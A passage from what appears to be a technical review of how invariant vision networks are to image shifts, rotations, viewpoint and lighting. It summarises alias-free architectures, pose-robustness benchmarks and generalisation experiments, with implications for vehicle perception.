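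cos²(ωt) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωt).

Michaeli and colleagues therefore replaced the usual nonlinear function with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns. The layer resamples the map on a finer grid, applies the quadratic, removes all frequencies above the original limit and returns to the original grid. In theory, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough, because any remaining aliasing affects only frequencies that the filter then removes. ConvNeXt, the CNN they modified, also rescales each position by its own factor. This also causes aliasing, so they used a single factor for the whole layer.

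*Alias-Free ViT* applies the same approach to a transformer. It uses a form of attention that multiplies two channels of the feature map position by position and adds up the products. This sum stays the same when both channels shift together, so the attention weights are invariant. Polynomials reduced accuracy too much, so the design keeps a standard nonlinear function, which makes its invariance only approximate.

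The two studies tested these designs on ImageNet with cyclic shifts. The last two columns give the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same.

| Network | Version | Accuracy | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ordinary | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| ConvNeXt | polyphase | 82.1% | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| ConvNeXt | alias-free | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
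| XCiT-Nano | ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| XCiT-Nano | polyphase | 68.4% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| XCiT-Nano | alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |

Polyphase sampling helped only slightly with shifts of a fraction of a pixel, and it lowered the transformer's accuracy by two points. The alias-free CNN lost about one point, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the change in rescaling. They also searched a set of fractional shifts for any that would make the network misclassify an image. The ordinary network classified 77.8% of images correctly at every shift, and the polyphase version 76.3%. The alias-free version managed 81.0%, the same as its accuracy without shifts.

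The alias-free network's advantage grew on images degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. As the corruption became more severe, networks without the guarantee went from losing 5% of their accuracy under fractional shifts to losing as much as 23%. The alias-free network lost none, as guaranteed. Learned invariance weakened on unfamiliar images, as it had in Azulay and Weiss's tests.

Guaranteeing invariance takes much more computation. The alias-free ConvNeXt took 418 hours to train instead of 84, and 9.2 milliseconds to classify an image instead of 1.4. A larger version of the transformer took 487 hours to train instead of 69. Michaeli and colleagues expect specialised code to narrow the gap, but a sixfold increase in running time is a serious obstacle for a vehicle that has to process several camera streams at once.

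### Quarter-turns and changes of size

Quarter-turns and mirror reflections, like whole-pixel shifts, map the pixel grid onto itself. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution to cover them. A group is a set of changes in which any two in succession amount to another change in the set, and each change has an inverse that undoes it. An ordinary convolution applies every shift to its kernel. A group convolution applies every combination of a shift and a turn:

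[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

Here f is the image, ψ the kernel, g one of the combinations and y a pixel position. With quarter-turns, the first layer produces four feature maps per kernel, one for each orientation. If the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns by 90 degrees and moves into the next map's place. For example, if a kernel detects vertical edges, its horizontal version detects the same edges after the turn. In deeper layers, each kernel has weights for all four orientations, and the layer turns and reorders these weights together so that its maps follow the same pattern.

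Pooling over the four orientations removes the dependence on them, and *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) does this only in the last layer. The output can be a map that turns with the image, for marking regions of tissue, or a single invariant answer for classification. Pooling earlier would discard useful information because, as Cohen and Welling explain, features that are already invariant cannot show whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly.

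In Cohen and Welling's tests on CIFAR-10, a network with quarter-turns and reflections built in had an error rate of 6.46%, compared with 9.45% for an ordinary network with about the same number of weights. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce these error rates but found a larger advantage, with 8.06% against 13.10%. The guarantee covers only multiples of 90 degrees and mirror images, so it does not apply to a camera that tilts by ten degrees. It is better suited to microscope slides and aerial photographs, which have no natural upright position, than to street scenes.

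Changes in size matter more on roads, because a pedestrian twice as far away appears half as tall. *Graded convolutional networks* (2026) describes a design that is invariant when the size changes by a power of two. The invariance is exact only within the range of sizes the network covers and approximate outside it.

### Why turned objects and new light are different

All these constructions rely on being able to calculate the changed image from the original. For shifts and quarter-turns, Cohen and Welling write the calculation as a look-up:

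(gf)(x) = f(g⁻¹x).

The value at position x in the new image is the value at the position it came from in the original. Fractional shifts and changes of size also require interpolation, but the original still contains all the information needed. However, a photograph of a person's front does not contain the information needed to show their back.

Suppose a pedestrian and a life-size cardboard figure of that pedestrian look identical from the front. From the side, one looks like a person and the other like a thin strip. An operation g that converted every frontal photograph into the correct side view would have to return two different results for the same input, which no function can do. A designer therefore has no such g to build into the network.

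Exact invariance to viewpoint for every possible object would also make the network less useful. If its answer f stayed the same from all sides, then

f(person, side) = f(person, front) = f(figure, front) = f(figure, side).

The network would have to give the same answer for the person and the cardboard figure even in side views, where the photographs differ clearly enough to tell them apart. It would therefore lose selectivity in those views.

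Flat objects are a partial exception. When a road sign turns slightly away from the camera, geometry determines how its image narrows, and no hidden surface comes into view. At a steep angle, however, the printed details become too small for the camera to resolve.

Light has a similar easy case. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same factor, a network can cancel the change by dividing by the average brightness, and *Graded convolutional networks* proves invariance to this change for one version of its design. But a new light source changes different parts of the scene by different amounts. In a simple model, a pixel's value is the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. A pale coat in shadow and a dark coat in full sun can then have the same value:

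0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

If the shadow moves away, the pale coat's value rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the dark coat's stays at 0.2. Because both coats start at 0.2, that value alone cannot determine whether the value will rise. At night the camera may record both coats as black, and no later calculation can recover the difference.

A network can still learn what people usually look like from behind or at night, but only tests can show how far that learning extends.

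### What remains for a real camera

The exact guarantees for shifts assume that the image wraps round at the edges. When its view shifts, an ordinary camera instead loses part of the scene on one side and gains new content on the other. Michaeli and colleagues concede that no general guarantee is possible in this case, because the object itself may leave the frame. Chaman and Dokmanić note that successive layers amplify even small differences at the edge and spread them across the image.

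An ordinary shift can be treated as a cyclic shift plus an error at the boundary. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) takes this approach to attention maps in models that process images and text, and proves that a frequency summary of the map changes by at most twice the relative size of the boundary error. A narrow strip of new content therefore has only a limited effect on that summary, but the result does not guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same.

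Experiments suggest that part of the benefit remains. Michaeli and colleagues moved the crop within a larger photograph by up to ten pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network was right at every position. The alias-free CNN scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary one and 2 points higher than the polyphase version, though it was about one point less accurate on unshifted images. *Alias-Free ViT* reports a similar advantage for its transformer. Cyclic shifts can also occur in practice, because a 360-degree panorama wraps round horizontally when the camera turns.

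Most movement on a road is more complicated than a shift of the whole image. As a car drives forward, objects ahead grow larger in the frame, and nearby objects move across it faster than distant ones, uncovering background. A pedestrian may also walk past a parked car. A guarantee for whole-image shifts covers neither case, so the objection that cyclic invariance means little for a real camera is largely right. The constructions remove one source of erratic outputs, but they do not make recognition reliable in a moving scene.

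Polyphase sampling has a further drawback for object detectors. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that it is not equivariant in the usual sense, because how its output moves depends on the chosen grid. If a single spike moves from the fourth position in a row to the fifth and then the sixth, its position in the smaller map goes from second to third and then stays at third. A network can recover the exact position if it records the chosen grid and returns the values to that grid when it enlarges the map. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) pairs its downsampling and upsampling layers to guarantee equivariance. The Gaussian-Hermite layer discards position when it centres the map on its largest value, and Singh and colleagues leave object detection to future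 work.

Alias-free networks preserve position information through every layer. After a half-pixel shift of the input, each layer of the alias-free ConvNeXt produced a correspondingly shifted map, with negligible numerical differences. In the ordinary and polyphase versions, the maps differed by at least 50% on average at every layer. This makes the alias-free design the most promising of these repairs for a detector, but both alias-free studies tested only classifiers. Neither measured how far an alias-free design would narrow the gap Manfredi and Wang found between a detector's best and worst alignments.

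## How well do vision systems recognise objects from unusual viewpoints?

No architecture can guarantee invariance to viewpoint, so a network has to learn from photographs what objects look like from different sides. Large photograph collections cover a narrow range of viewpoints, because people mostly photograph things upright and from familiar angles. Experimenters can measure how far recognition extends beyond these angles by changing an object's pose (its position and orientation relative to the camera).

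### Turning an object until the classifier fails

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to control the pose exactly. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best: 20 vehicles and 10 street items such as traffic lights, all from ImageNet classes. Inception-v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, recognised the rendered objects 83% of the time in ordinary views, compared with 77% for ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the renderings was not the main problem.

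The experimenters then turned each object to random angles about all three axes and placed it at random positions in front of the camera, against a plain background. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these poses. Dimming or brightening the light typically changed the network's accuracy on an object by about two percentage points, although accuracy was already too low to fall much further. When the network recognised an object in one pose, turning the object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error.

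Other networks failed on most of the same poses. Of the poses found to fool Inception-v3, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50, two CNNs trained on the same photographs. The detector YOLOv3, trained on COCO, failed on 75.5% of them. A second network trained on similar pictures would therefore be a poor safeguard against such errors.

The 3% figure comes from random poses that included buses hanging upside down and buses so far away that they covered few pixels, and most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera. Road vehicles normally turn only about a vertical axis, so the figure does not estimate how often a car would misidentify a bus. But vehicles do overturn, and Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of unusual poses that the network misclassified, then reproduced the errors with their models.

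A bigger worry for developers is that the obvious remedy, adding the failing poses of the 30 objects to the training data, did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same classes. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects looked from new angles, but not how buses or traffic lights do in general. Searching for failing poses can still be a useful test before release, because it finds failures that a fixed set of photographs might miss.

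### Photographs with random poses

To test recognition for *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked online workers to photograph objects in their homes, giving each worker randomly chosen instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera position. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Its terms forbid training on it, and each image has a one-pixel red border so that researchers can search for copies in other datasets.

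Image classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the classes the two datasets share, even though most objects in ObjectNet were centred and unobstructed. Classifiers that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap remained large.

Rotation, background and camera position all varied together, so the overall drop does not measure the effect of viewpoint alone. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the collection is biased towards indoor objects that many people own and can move. ObjectNet therefore cannot show how well a network recognises objects on the road, such as a lorry seen from behind.

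### What larger training sets changed

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the rendering experiment with 38 newer networks. They rotated 17 objects, including a fire engine, a jeep and a park bench, around one axis at a time. They showed each object against two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one, producing 27,540 images. Accuracy was on average 29.5 points lower than for nearly upright views, with drops of 14.5 to 45.5 points for individual networks.

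The amount of training data made the clearest difference. Networks trained only on ImageNet's roughly one million images did worst, those trained on a version with about 21,000 classes did better, and the most robust network was trained on 300 million images. But a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures was no more robust than that one. Abbas and Deny suggest that the training method also mattered, because the developers of the most robust network had rotated and sheared its training images.

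However, rotating a photograph does not show another side of the object. The network trained on rotated images did very well when the experimenters rotated whole test images, but less well when they turned the object itself. All the networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the image plane. From that angle, the most robust network confused a tank with a shield and a cannon with a harp.

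Errors also multiplied when Abbas and Deny combined changes. For most networks, the accuracy on objects that they had both turned and resized was close to a simple product:

accuracy(turned and resized) ≈ accuracy(turned) × accuracy(resized).

By this rule, a network that is right on 80% of turned objects and 90% of resized ones is right on only 72% of objects that are both turned and resized. A test that varies one factor at a time would overestimate how well a detector recognises, for example, a distant cyclist who has fallen over. In the experiment, the best network's accuracy fell to 75% with both changes, and the worst network's fell by 78 percentage points.

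Accuracy fell much less on real photographs than on rendered images. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a set of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. People filming this way rarely capture an object from below or upside down, so the videos contain fewer of the views that cause errors. The rendered tests therefore exaggerate the loss of accuracy in everyday use, though the videos may miss the rare views that matter most in an accident.

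### People given more time

None of these experiments directly compared networks with people, and some views might be difficult for anyone. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed 24 people rendered images of 51 objects, either upright or turned. Each person saw an image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by half a second of flickering noise, and then chose between two names. In a second round, the same people could look at each image for as long as they liked, and they took two seconds on average. The networks chose between the same two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

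| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People recognised turned objects as well as upright ones when they had unlimited time, but at 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the five vision networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that the brain needs an extra process to recognise unusual poses. Earlier studies suggest that visual signals travel mainly forward through the brain for about the first 80 milliseconds, before later areas start sending signals back to earlier ones. The flickering noise may interrupt this feedback. Alternatively, the brain may need time to accumulate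 enough evidence from a noisy signal. The five networks pass each image through a fixed number of layers, so they could not use extra time in either way.

The improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the best evidence for an effect of time, because the procedure was otherwise the same. In the condition with unlimited time, the two names were also visible from the start, and the participants had already seen the same images briefly. Knowing that an image shows either a stretcher or a matchstick makes it easier to interpret. A driver also would not always have two seconds to spare, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres in that time.

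People with little time also made different mistakes from the networks. Ollikka and colleagues measured the overlap while allowing for chance. If two viewers are right with probabilities p and q, they are both right or both wrong by chance in a proportion

c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

of trials. For two viewers who are each right 70% of the time, c is 0.58. If a is the agreement actually observed, their error consistency is

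κ = (a − c)/(1 − c),

which is zero when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Pairs of networks had significantly higher consistency than pairs of a network and a group of people. All the networks called the stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape even at 40 milliseconds. A jellyfish that resembled a lampshade fooled many people but none of the networks, which may have relied on its fine markings.

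The choice of images put the networks at some disadvantage. The experimenters had used another network, EfficientNet, to select the poses, and it had misidentified nearly half the turned images. The five networks averaged 80% on the turned images that EfficientNet had recognised and 54% on the others. People with unlimited time were close to 100% on both, so the networks still did worse than people, but by less than their overall average suggests.

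Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people with unlimited time, so deep networks are capable of this task. Vision-language models, like people, can consider the two names while processing the image, but this alone does not explain Gemini's result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could do the same and did worse. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training data may also have been different. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is little evidence of how current products compare.

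### Accidental and unfamiliar views

Perception modules can also use the features of a foundation model without asking it to name the object. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, tested how steadily such features change as the camera moves around an object. They calculated an instability score for each view v by comparing its features f(v) with those of the neighbouring views N(v):

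instability(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ d(f(v), f(u)), with the sum over all u in N(v).

Here d is the distance between two feature vectors, so the score is high if a small camera movement changes the features a lot. A view counted as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and dataset. The data were CO3D and 8,200 rendered household products, each shown from 72 directions five degrees apart.

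Some of the unstable views were accidental: the camera happened to line up with the object in a way that hid its shape. A painting seen edge-on looks like a thin strip, and a dresser seen from an unlucky angle can look like a book. Others were out-of-distribution (OOD) views, which show enough of the object to identify it but are rare in training data. One model mistook a mattress seen from the front for a computer, probably because its training data contained many more laptops than mattresses from that angle.

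Michalkiewicz and colleagues separated the two kinds of view automatically by clustering each model's features. The clustering agreed with a person's judgement of which views were accidental 78% of the time on average, so the groups used for the following accuracies on rendered products are approximate. They kept each model's features fixed and trained one additional layer to name the product category.

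| Model | Stable views | OOD views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| DreamSim | 98.0% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% |

CLIP, which learned by matching 400 million images with their captions, was less stable than ConvNeXt or DreamSim, which combines several models to imitate people's judgements of similarity. On the real videos in CO3D, CLIP's accuracy fell from 98.8% on stable views to 77.5% on accidental ones, which here also included views of objects briefly hidden behind something else.

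Across the nine models in the study, the sets of accidental views overlapped moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) views barely overlapped, at 0.12. This is plausible because the object's geometry determines whether a view is accidental, while each model's training determines which views are unfamiliar. A second foundation model might therefore recognise an object from a view that is OOD for the first. For accidental views, a second camera in a different place would probably help more, because the first image lacks part of the object's shape.

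### DINOv3 and the choice of object

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, compared how well seven foundation models locate objects as well as recognise them. The researchers stored the features of small image patches, each labelled as one of 15 object classes or as background. For an image from a new angle, the system labelled each patch according to the 30 most similar stored patches. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over all classes, with a maximum of 1.

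In the easiest setting, the stored images covered four angles between 0 and 90 degrees, and the test angles lay between them. In the extreme setting, the stored images covered only one angle, and the test images were up to 90 degrees from that angle.

| Model | Easiest setting | Extreme setting |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
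| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, had the highest average in every setting, but in the extreme setting it was among the worst of the seven models on coat racks and guitar stands. This may be because both objects are thin, so a small change of angle moves most of their outline, but Lilova and colleagues do not determine the exact cause. A warehouse robot that has to avoid shelving or poles could therefore do worse with DINOv3 than with a model that has a lower average.

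This test measured angles from the first frame of each video, wherever filming began, so 90 degrees is not necessarily a side view. Some of the ground-truth outlines were wrong, particularly for beds, which lowered every model's score on that class. Comparisons between models are more reliable than any single score, but the ranking depends on the task. DINOv2 was ahead of CLIP on both benchmarks, yet on CO3D's out-of-distribution views CLIP named 95.2% of objects correctly and DINOv2 only 84.0%.

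### How an average hides a failing angle

Unstable views made up at most about 3% of the views in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' data, so they hardly affect an average. When CLIP had to match the rendered products directly to category names, the right name was among its first five guesses for 68.7% of stable views but only 3.0% of accidental ones. If 97% of all views were stable and 3% accidental, the overall figure would be

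0.97 × 68.7% + 0.03 × 3.0% ≈ 66.7%.

The average is only two points below the result for stable views, although CLIP fails on nearly every accidental view.

On a road, such a cluster of errors is more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones. Suppose a detector always misses a van within a 15-degree band of viewing angles and always finds it otherwise. If all angles are equally common, it is right 95.8% of the time. A second detector with the same accuracy might make its errors at random, independently from one camera frame to the next. It would almost never miss the van in all of ten successive frames, so a system that combined several frames would soon detect it. If the van stood across the road at an angle within the failing band, the first detector would miss it in every frame from that direction, however many the system combined. Real errors lie somewhere between these extremes,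 but average accuracy does not distinguish the two detectors.

As with the cells of the pedestrian grid, overall accuracy weights each angle by its share of the test set. Out-of-plane turns of 90 degrees, where Abbas and Deny's networks were weakest, might be rare in a general collection but common at a junction where traffic crosses. Reporting accuracy separately for each band of angles and each class of object would reveal such weaknesses, but it requires many more test images, especially for combinations of angle, distance and light. It also doesn't explain why networks do badly in a particular band, because none of these studies controlled which views the networks had seen in training.

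### Features that have to change with pose

A vehicle needs to know which way another car is facing as well as that it is a car. For this purpose, a feature must not be invariant to pose. Let x(0°) and x(180°) be images of the same car from the front and from behind, and suppose that a feature f is the same for both. Any later layer h then has to give the same answer for both:

h(f(x(0°))) = h(f(x(180°))).

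If h outputs 0° for both images, it is right for the first and wrong by 180° for the second. An output of 90° is wrong by 90° for both. No choice of h can bring both errors below 90°, however much training data the team uses, because f has already discarded the difference between the images. The planner could then mistake an oncoming car for one driving ahead in the same direction. Objects that look the same after a turn, such as plain traffic cones, are an exception because they have no direction to estimate.

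In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) call a model pose-aware if images of an object in similar poses have similar features and the similarity decreases as the poses move apart. They tested 31 versions of foundation models from ten families on 125 objects, mostly household items and industrial parts. For each object, they rendered 162 reference images with known rotations and used each model's features to find the five most similar to a new image. When the new image was also a rendering, about 8% of these matches were more than 90 degrees from the true pose. With real photographs, the share rose to 44%, even though the experimenters had cut out the object using its true outline, which a vehicle would have to find for itself.

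Larger models were not reliably better. A small DINOv3 model with 21 million weights scored 0.777 on real photographs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the reference images. The largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion weights, scored 0.771, a difference well within the test's uncertainty. The best model also varied by object. One model that ranked about 13th on average was the best on 30 of the 125 objects.

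For rendered images, pose information was usually strongest a little less than halfway through the network, and the last layer was almost never the best. For real photographs, the best layer was usually later, either about 70% of the way through or at the end. Yeasmin and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which middle layers preserve more detail about pose, while later layers cope better with changes in light and background. A perception module can use both kinds of layer by taking a car's direction from those that still vary with pose and its class from those that discard this variation.

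A module that reports both class and direction should therefore have a low but nonzero instability score, as defined by Michalkiewicz and colleagues. Its features should change gradually as the camera moves, without the sudden jumps that mark an unstable view.

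## When does a network recognise an object in a view or light it was never shown in?

The networks in the viewpoint experiments learned from huge photograph collections, and the experimenters did not control which viewpoints those collections included for each object. If such a network misidentifies an overturned bus, it may have seen no overturned buses in training, or it may have seen some and learned little from them. Smaller experiments can separate these explanations. The experimenter builds the training set as a grid, like the pedestrian one, leaves some cells empty and tests the network on those cells.

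### Filling more cells of the grid

For their main dataset, Madan and colleagues rendered 15,000 street scenes with cars at various distances, among trees, pedestrians and buildings and under different skies. The scenes show five car models from angles between the front and the side. They divided this quarter-circle into five 18-degree bands, which gives 25 combinations of model and band. They reserved five combinations for testing, using each model and each band once, so every model and every band still appeared in training. They then trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 20 combinations, keeping the total at 3,400 images.

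Each network classified both the car model and the viewing band. Its score was the geometric mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either accuracy is low. The score on combinations of model and band held out of training rose as training covered more combinations. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, with handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes, and with five CNN designs.

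Madan and colleagues tested whether a fuller grid helps only because it contains views closer to the missing ones. They added cells in order of their distance from the reserved cells, starting with the nearest. Accuracy on the test images still rose, even though each addition was less like those images than the one before. Networks trained on more cells were also better at judging the viewpoint of four car models absent from training, and at naming familiar models seen from between the side and the back. This last test goes beyond unseen combinations, because no car appeared from those angles in training.

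The architecture also mattered for digits in different positions. Removing the network's final pooling layer reduced its accuracy at naming digits in unseen combinations of digit and position to the baseline. No comparable layer exists for changes in a car's orientation.

### One network or two

A perception module needs both the class and the direction of a vehicle, and can compute them in one network or two. Madan and colleagues compared two separate networks with a shared network that splits into two branches only at the end. On new images from the training cells, the shared network did as well as the separate ones or slightly better. On the reserved cells, the separate networks were far more accurate in every dataset. Versions that split elsewhere fell in between, and accuracy declined steadily as the two tasks shared more layers.

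The separate networks had twice as many units, but this does not explain their advantage. Two separate networks, each a quarter of the usual width, still did much better than a shared network four times the usual width, which had eight times as many units as the two combined. Splitting the tasks therefore need not increase the computation in a vehicle.

The likely reason is the conflict between class and pose described in the previous section. Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues had already pointed out this conflict in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs* (2015). A shared layer has to preserve both kinds of information, whereas each separate network can discard what its task does not need. A team that chose between the designs by in-distribution accuracy would see no reason to use separate networks.

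### Scoring a single unit

Madan and colleagues looked for traces of this specialisation in individual units. Let aᵢⱼ be a unit's average activity for category i seen from view j, and let p be its preferred category, the one with the highest average over all views. Write â for the average activity for p and ā for the average over all other categories. The selectivity score is

S = (â − ā)/(â + ā),

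which is 1 if the unit responds only to its preferred category and 0 if it responds to all categories equally. The invariance score is

I = 1 − (maxⱼ aₚⱼ − minⱼ aₚⱼ),

which subtracts the range of the unit's activity for its preferred category from 1. The combined score is their geometric mean, √(S × I), so a unit needs both properties to score well.

Suppose a unit has activities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.2 for its preferred car model in the five viewing bands, and 0.1 for every other model. Then â is 0.73 and ā is 0.1, so

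S = 0.63/0.83 ≈ 0.76,
I = 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3,
√(S × I) ≈ 0.48.

The unit separates its model well from the others on average, but nearly stops responding in the last band. If its activity there were 0.8, selectivity would rise only to 0.79, but invariance would rise to 0.9 and the combined score to 0.84. Madan and colleagues also rescale each unit's activities so that the lowest cell of the grid becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This widens the contrast in the example, and the two combined scores become 0.35 and 0.94.

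For units that mainly distinguish viewpoints, the calculation swaps the roles of category and view. In the shared networks, about half the units in the last convolutional layer mainly distinguished viewpoints, and the other half mainly distinguished categories. The median combined score rose as training covered more cells, and it was higher in the separate networks than in the shared ones. Invariance changed more than selectivity in both comparisons.

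### When only some categories show a change

A team can rarely photograph every kind of object in every condition, so it matters whether seeing some objects in a condition helps a network recognise others in it. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, tested this with changes applied to the image itself, such as blurring. They trained networks to recognise either the faces of 388 people or the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Some categories appeared in training both with and without the change, and the rest only without it. They then tested the networks on changed images of the categories that had appeared only unchanged in training.

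Accuracy on categories never shown with a given image change in training rose as more of the other categories were shown with it. For blurring and similar filters, it rose in proportion to the number of categories shown with the change when the images were faces, but with diminishing returns on ImageNet. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that learning transfers more easily between faces because they look more alike. Rotations of 90 or 180 degrees were much harder, and accuracy on the categories never rotated in training rose by only a few percent.

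When only a few categories had changed images in the training set, the network recognised changed images of those categories almost perfectly, but it tended to assign changed images of other categories to them too. The change itself had become evidence for those few categories, just as dim light became evidence against crouching in the pedestrian grid. A team that adds night pictures only of lorries could cause the same fault, because the network may learn to associate darkness with lorries.

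### Which new angles a network can handle

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same question for rotated objects. The researchers trained networks to tell apart 50 aeroplanes, cars or irregular figures made of blocks. In training, between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared from all angles, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range of orientations, such as aeroplanes with their noses pointing down. The total was always 200,000 images, 4,000 per object. The networks were ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, the brain-inspired CORnet-S and a vision transformer.

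The more objects the networks had seen from all angles, the better they recognised the others from unseen angles. The improvement was very uneven, however, and Cooper and colleagues found that three kinds of new view accounted for most of it:

- views only a small turn away from a familiar one;
- familiar views rotated within the image plane, as if someone had tilted the camera;
- views with the same outline as a familiar one, such as an aeroplane from behind when training had shown it from the front.

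They turned these observations into a model that predicts accuracy for each orientation. Any change of orientation amounts to a single turn by some angle φ about some axis e. If c is the direction in which the camera points, the first two parts of the model are

A = 1 − φ/180°,
E = |c · e|,

where both c and e have length 1. A is high for small turns. E is 1 if the object turns about the camera's line of sight and 0 if it turns about an axis at right angles to that line. The model takes the highest value of each over all familiar orientations, repeats the calculation for the matching outlines, passes each result through an S-shaped curve and adds them up.

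The model's predictions correlated with the networks' accuracy at above 0.8 in every experimental condition. Cooper and colleagues had tuned the curves to maximise this correlation, so it shows how well the three rules describe the pattern but is weaker evidence that they would predict it for a new network. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of accuracy. Accuracy across the orientations they classed as generalisable was always well above chance (2% with 50 objects), though their threshold deliberately included some orientations that were only just above it. In the other orientations, accuracy was at chance or below.

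Road vehicles mostly turn about a vertical axis, which the model treats as a difficult rotation. Suppose a network's training images show a particular van only from the front, and a camera at road level then records it from the side. The van has turned by 90 degrees about the vertical axis, so A is 0.5 and E is 0. If it had instead rolled onto its side while still facing the camera, A would again be 0.5, but E would be 1. The model therefore predicts better recognition of the overturned van than of the upright van viewed from the side. This is an extreme case, because a real training set would contain side views of similar vans.

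The pattern also limits how much a developer can gain by rotating training pictures. When Cooper and colleagues rotated theirs, accuracy became high in the orientations the networks could already partly handle, which fits Abbas and Deny's results for the network trained on rotated images. Pretraining on ImageNet did not change the pattern much either.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on rotation within the image plane, which transferred well between Cooper and colleagues' objects but poorly between Zaidi and colleagues' categories. Cooper and colleagues' networks saw the familiar objects in the full range of orientations, while each of Zaidi and colleagues' networks saw only one fixed rotation. Seeing intermediate angles may help a network learn how features change as they turn, but the studies also used different objects and numbers of categories, so the cause of the conflicting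 results remains uncertain.

Networks that had seen aeroplanes from all angles became better at recognising block figures from unseen angles, and vice versa, although every figure had appeared in training from at least a few angles. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the experimenters retrained networks on several views of each object but left out all cars, all planes or all chairs. The networks' judgements of 3D shape did not match people's for the missing category.

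### New light, and three ways to improve accuracy

Lighting, like viewpoint, can be one side of the grid. For *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues used a robot arm to photograph five small objects, including a cup and a stuffed dolphin, under a ceiling light and under white, red, green and blue spotlights. They also used rendered cars, toy vehicles and digits, with viewpoint or position as the second factor. Every object and every condition appeared in training, so the tests covered only unseen combinations.

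When training covered the fewest combinations, between a fifth and two fifths of the grid, ResNet-18 was 20 to 70 percentage points less accurate on the missing ones according to the paper's text, or 40 to almost 80 points according to a chart caption. When training covered a medium number of combinations, the drop was 10 to 50 points. For the small objects under different lights, accuracy was still more than 10 points lower when training covered four fifths of the combinations, even though the network had seen every object under most of the lights and every light on most of the objects.

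Sakai and colleagues then tried three changes to the training procedure. The simplest was to train for 1,000 passes through the images instead of 100. In-distribution accuracy had stopped improving by then, but accuracy on the missing combinations often kept rising. Longer training produced the largest gain in the study, 22.2 points. Developers commonly stop when held-out accuracy levels off, which in these cases would have been too early.

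The second change concerned batch normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer using their averages over a small batch of training images. The network also keeps a running average for later use:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × batch average.

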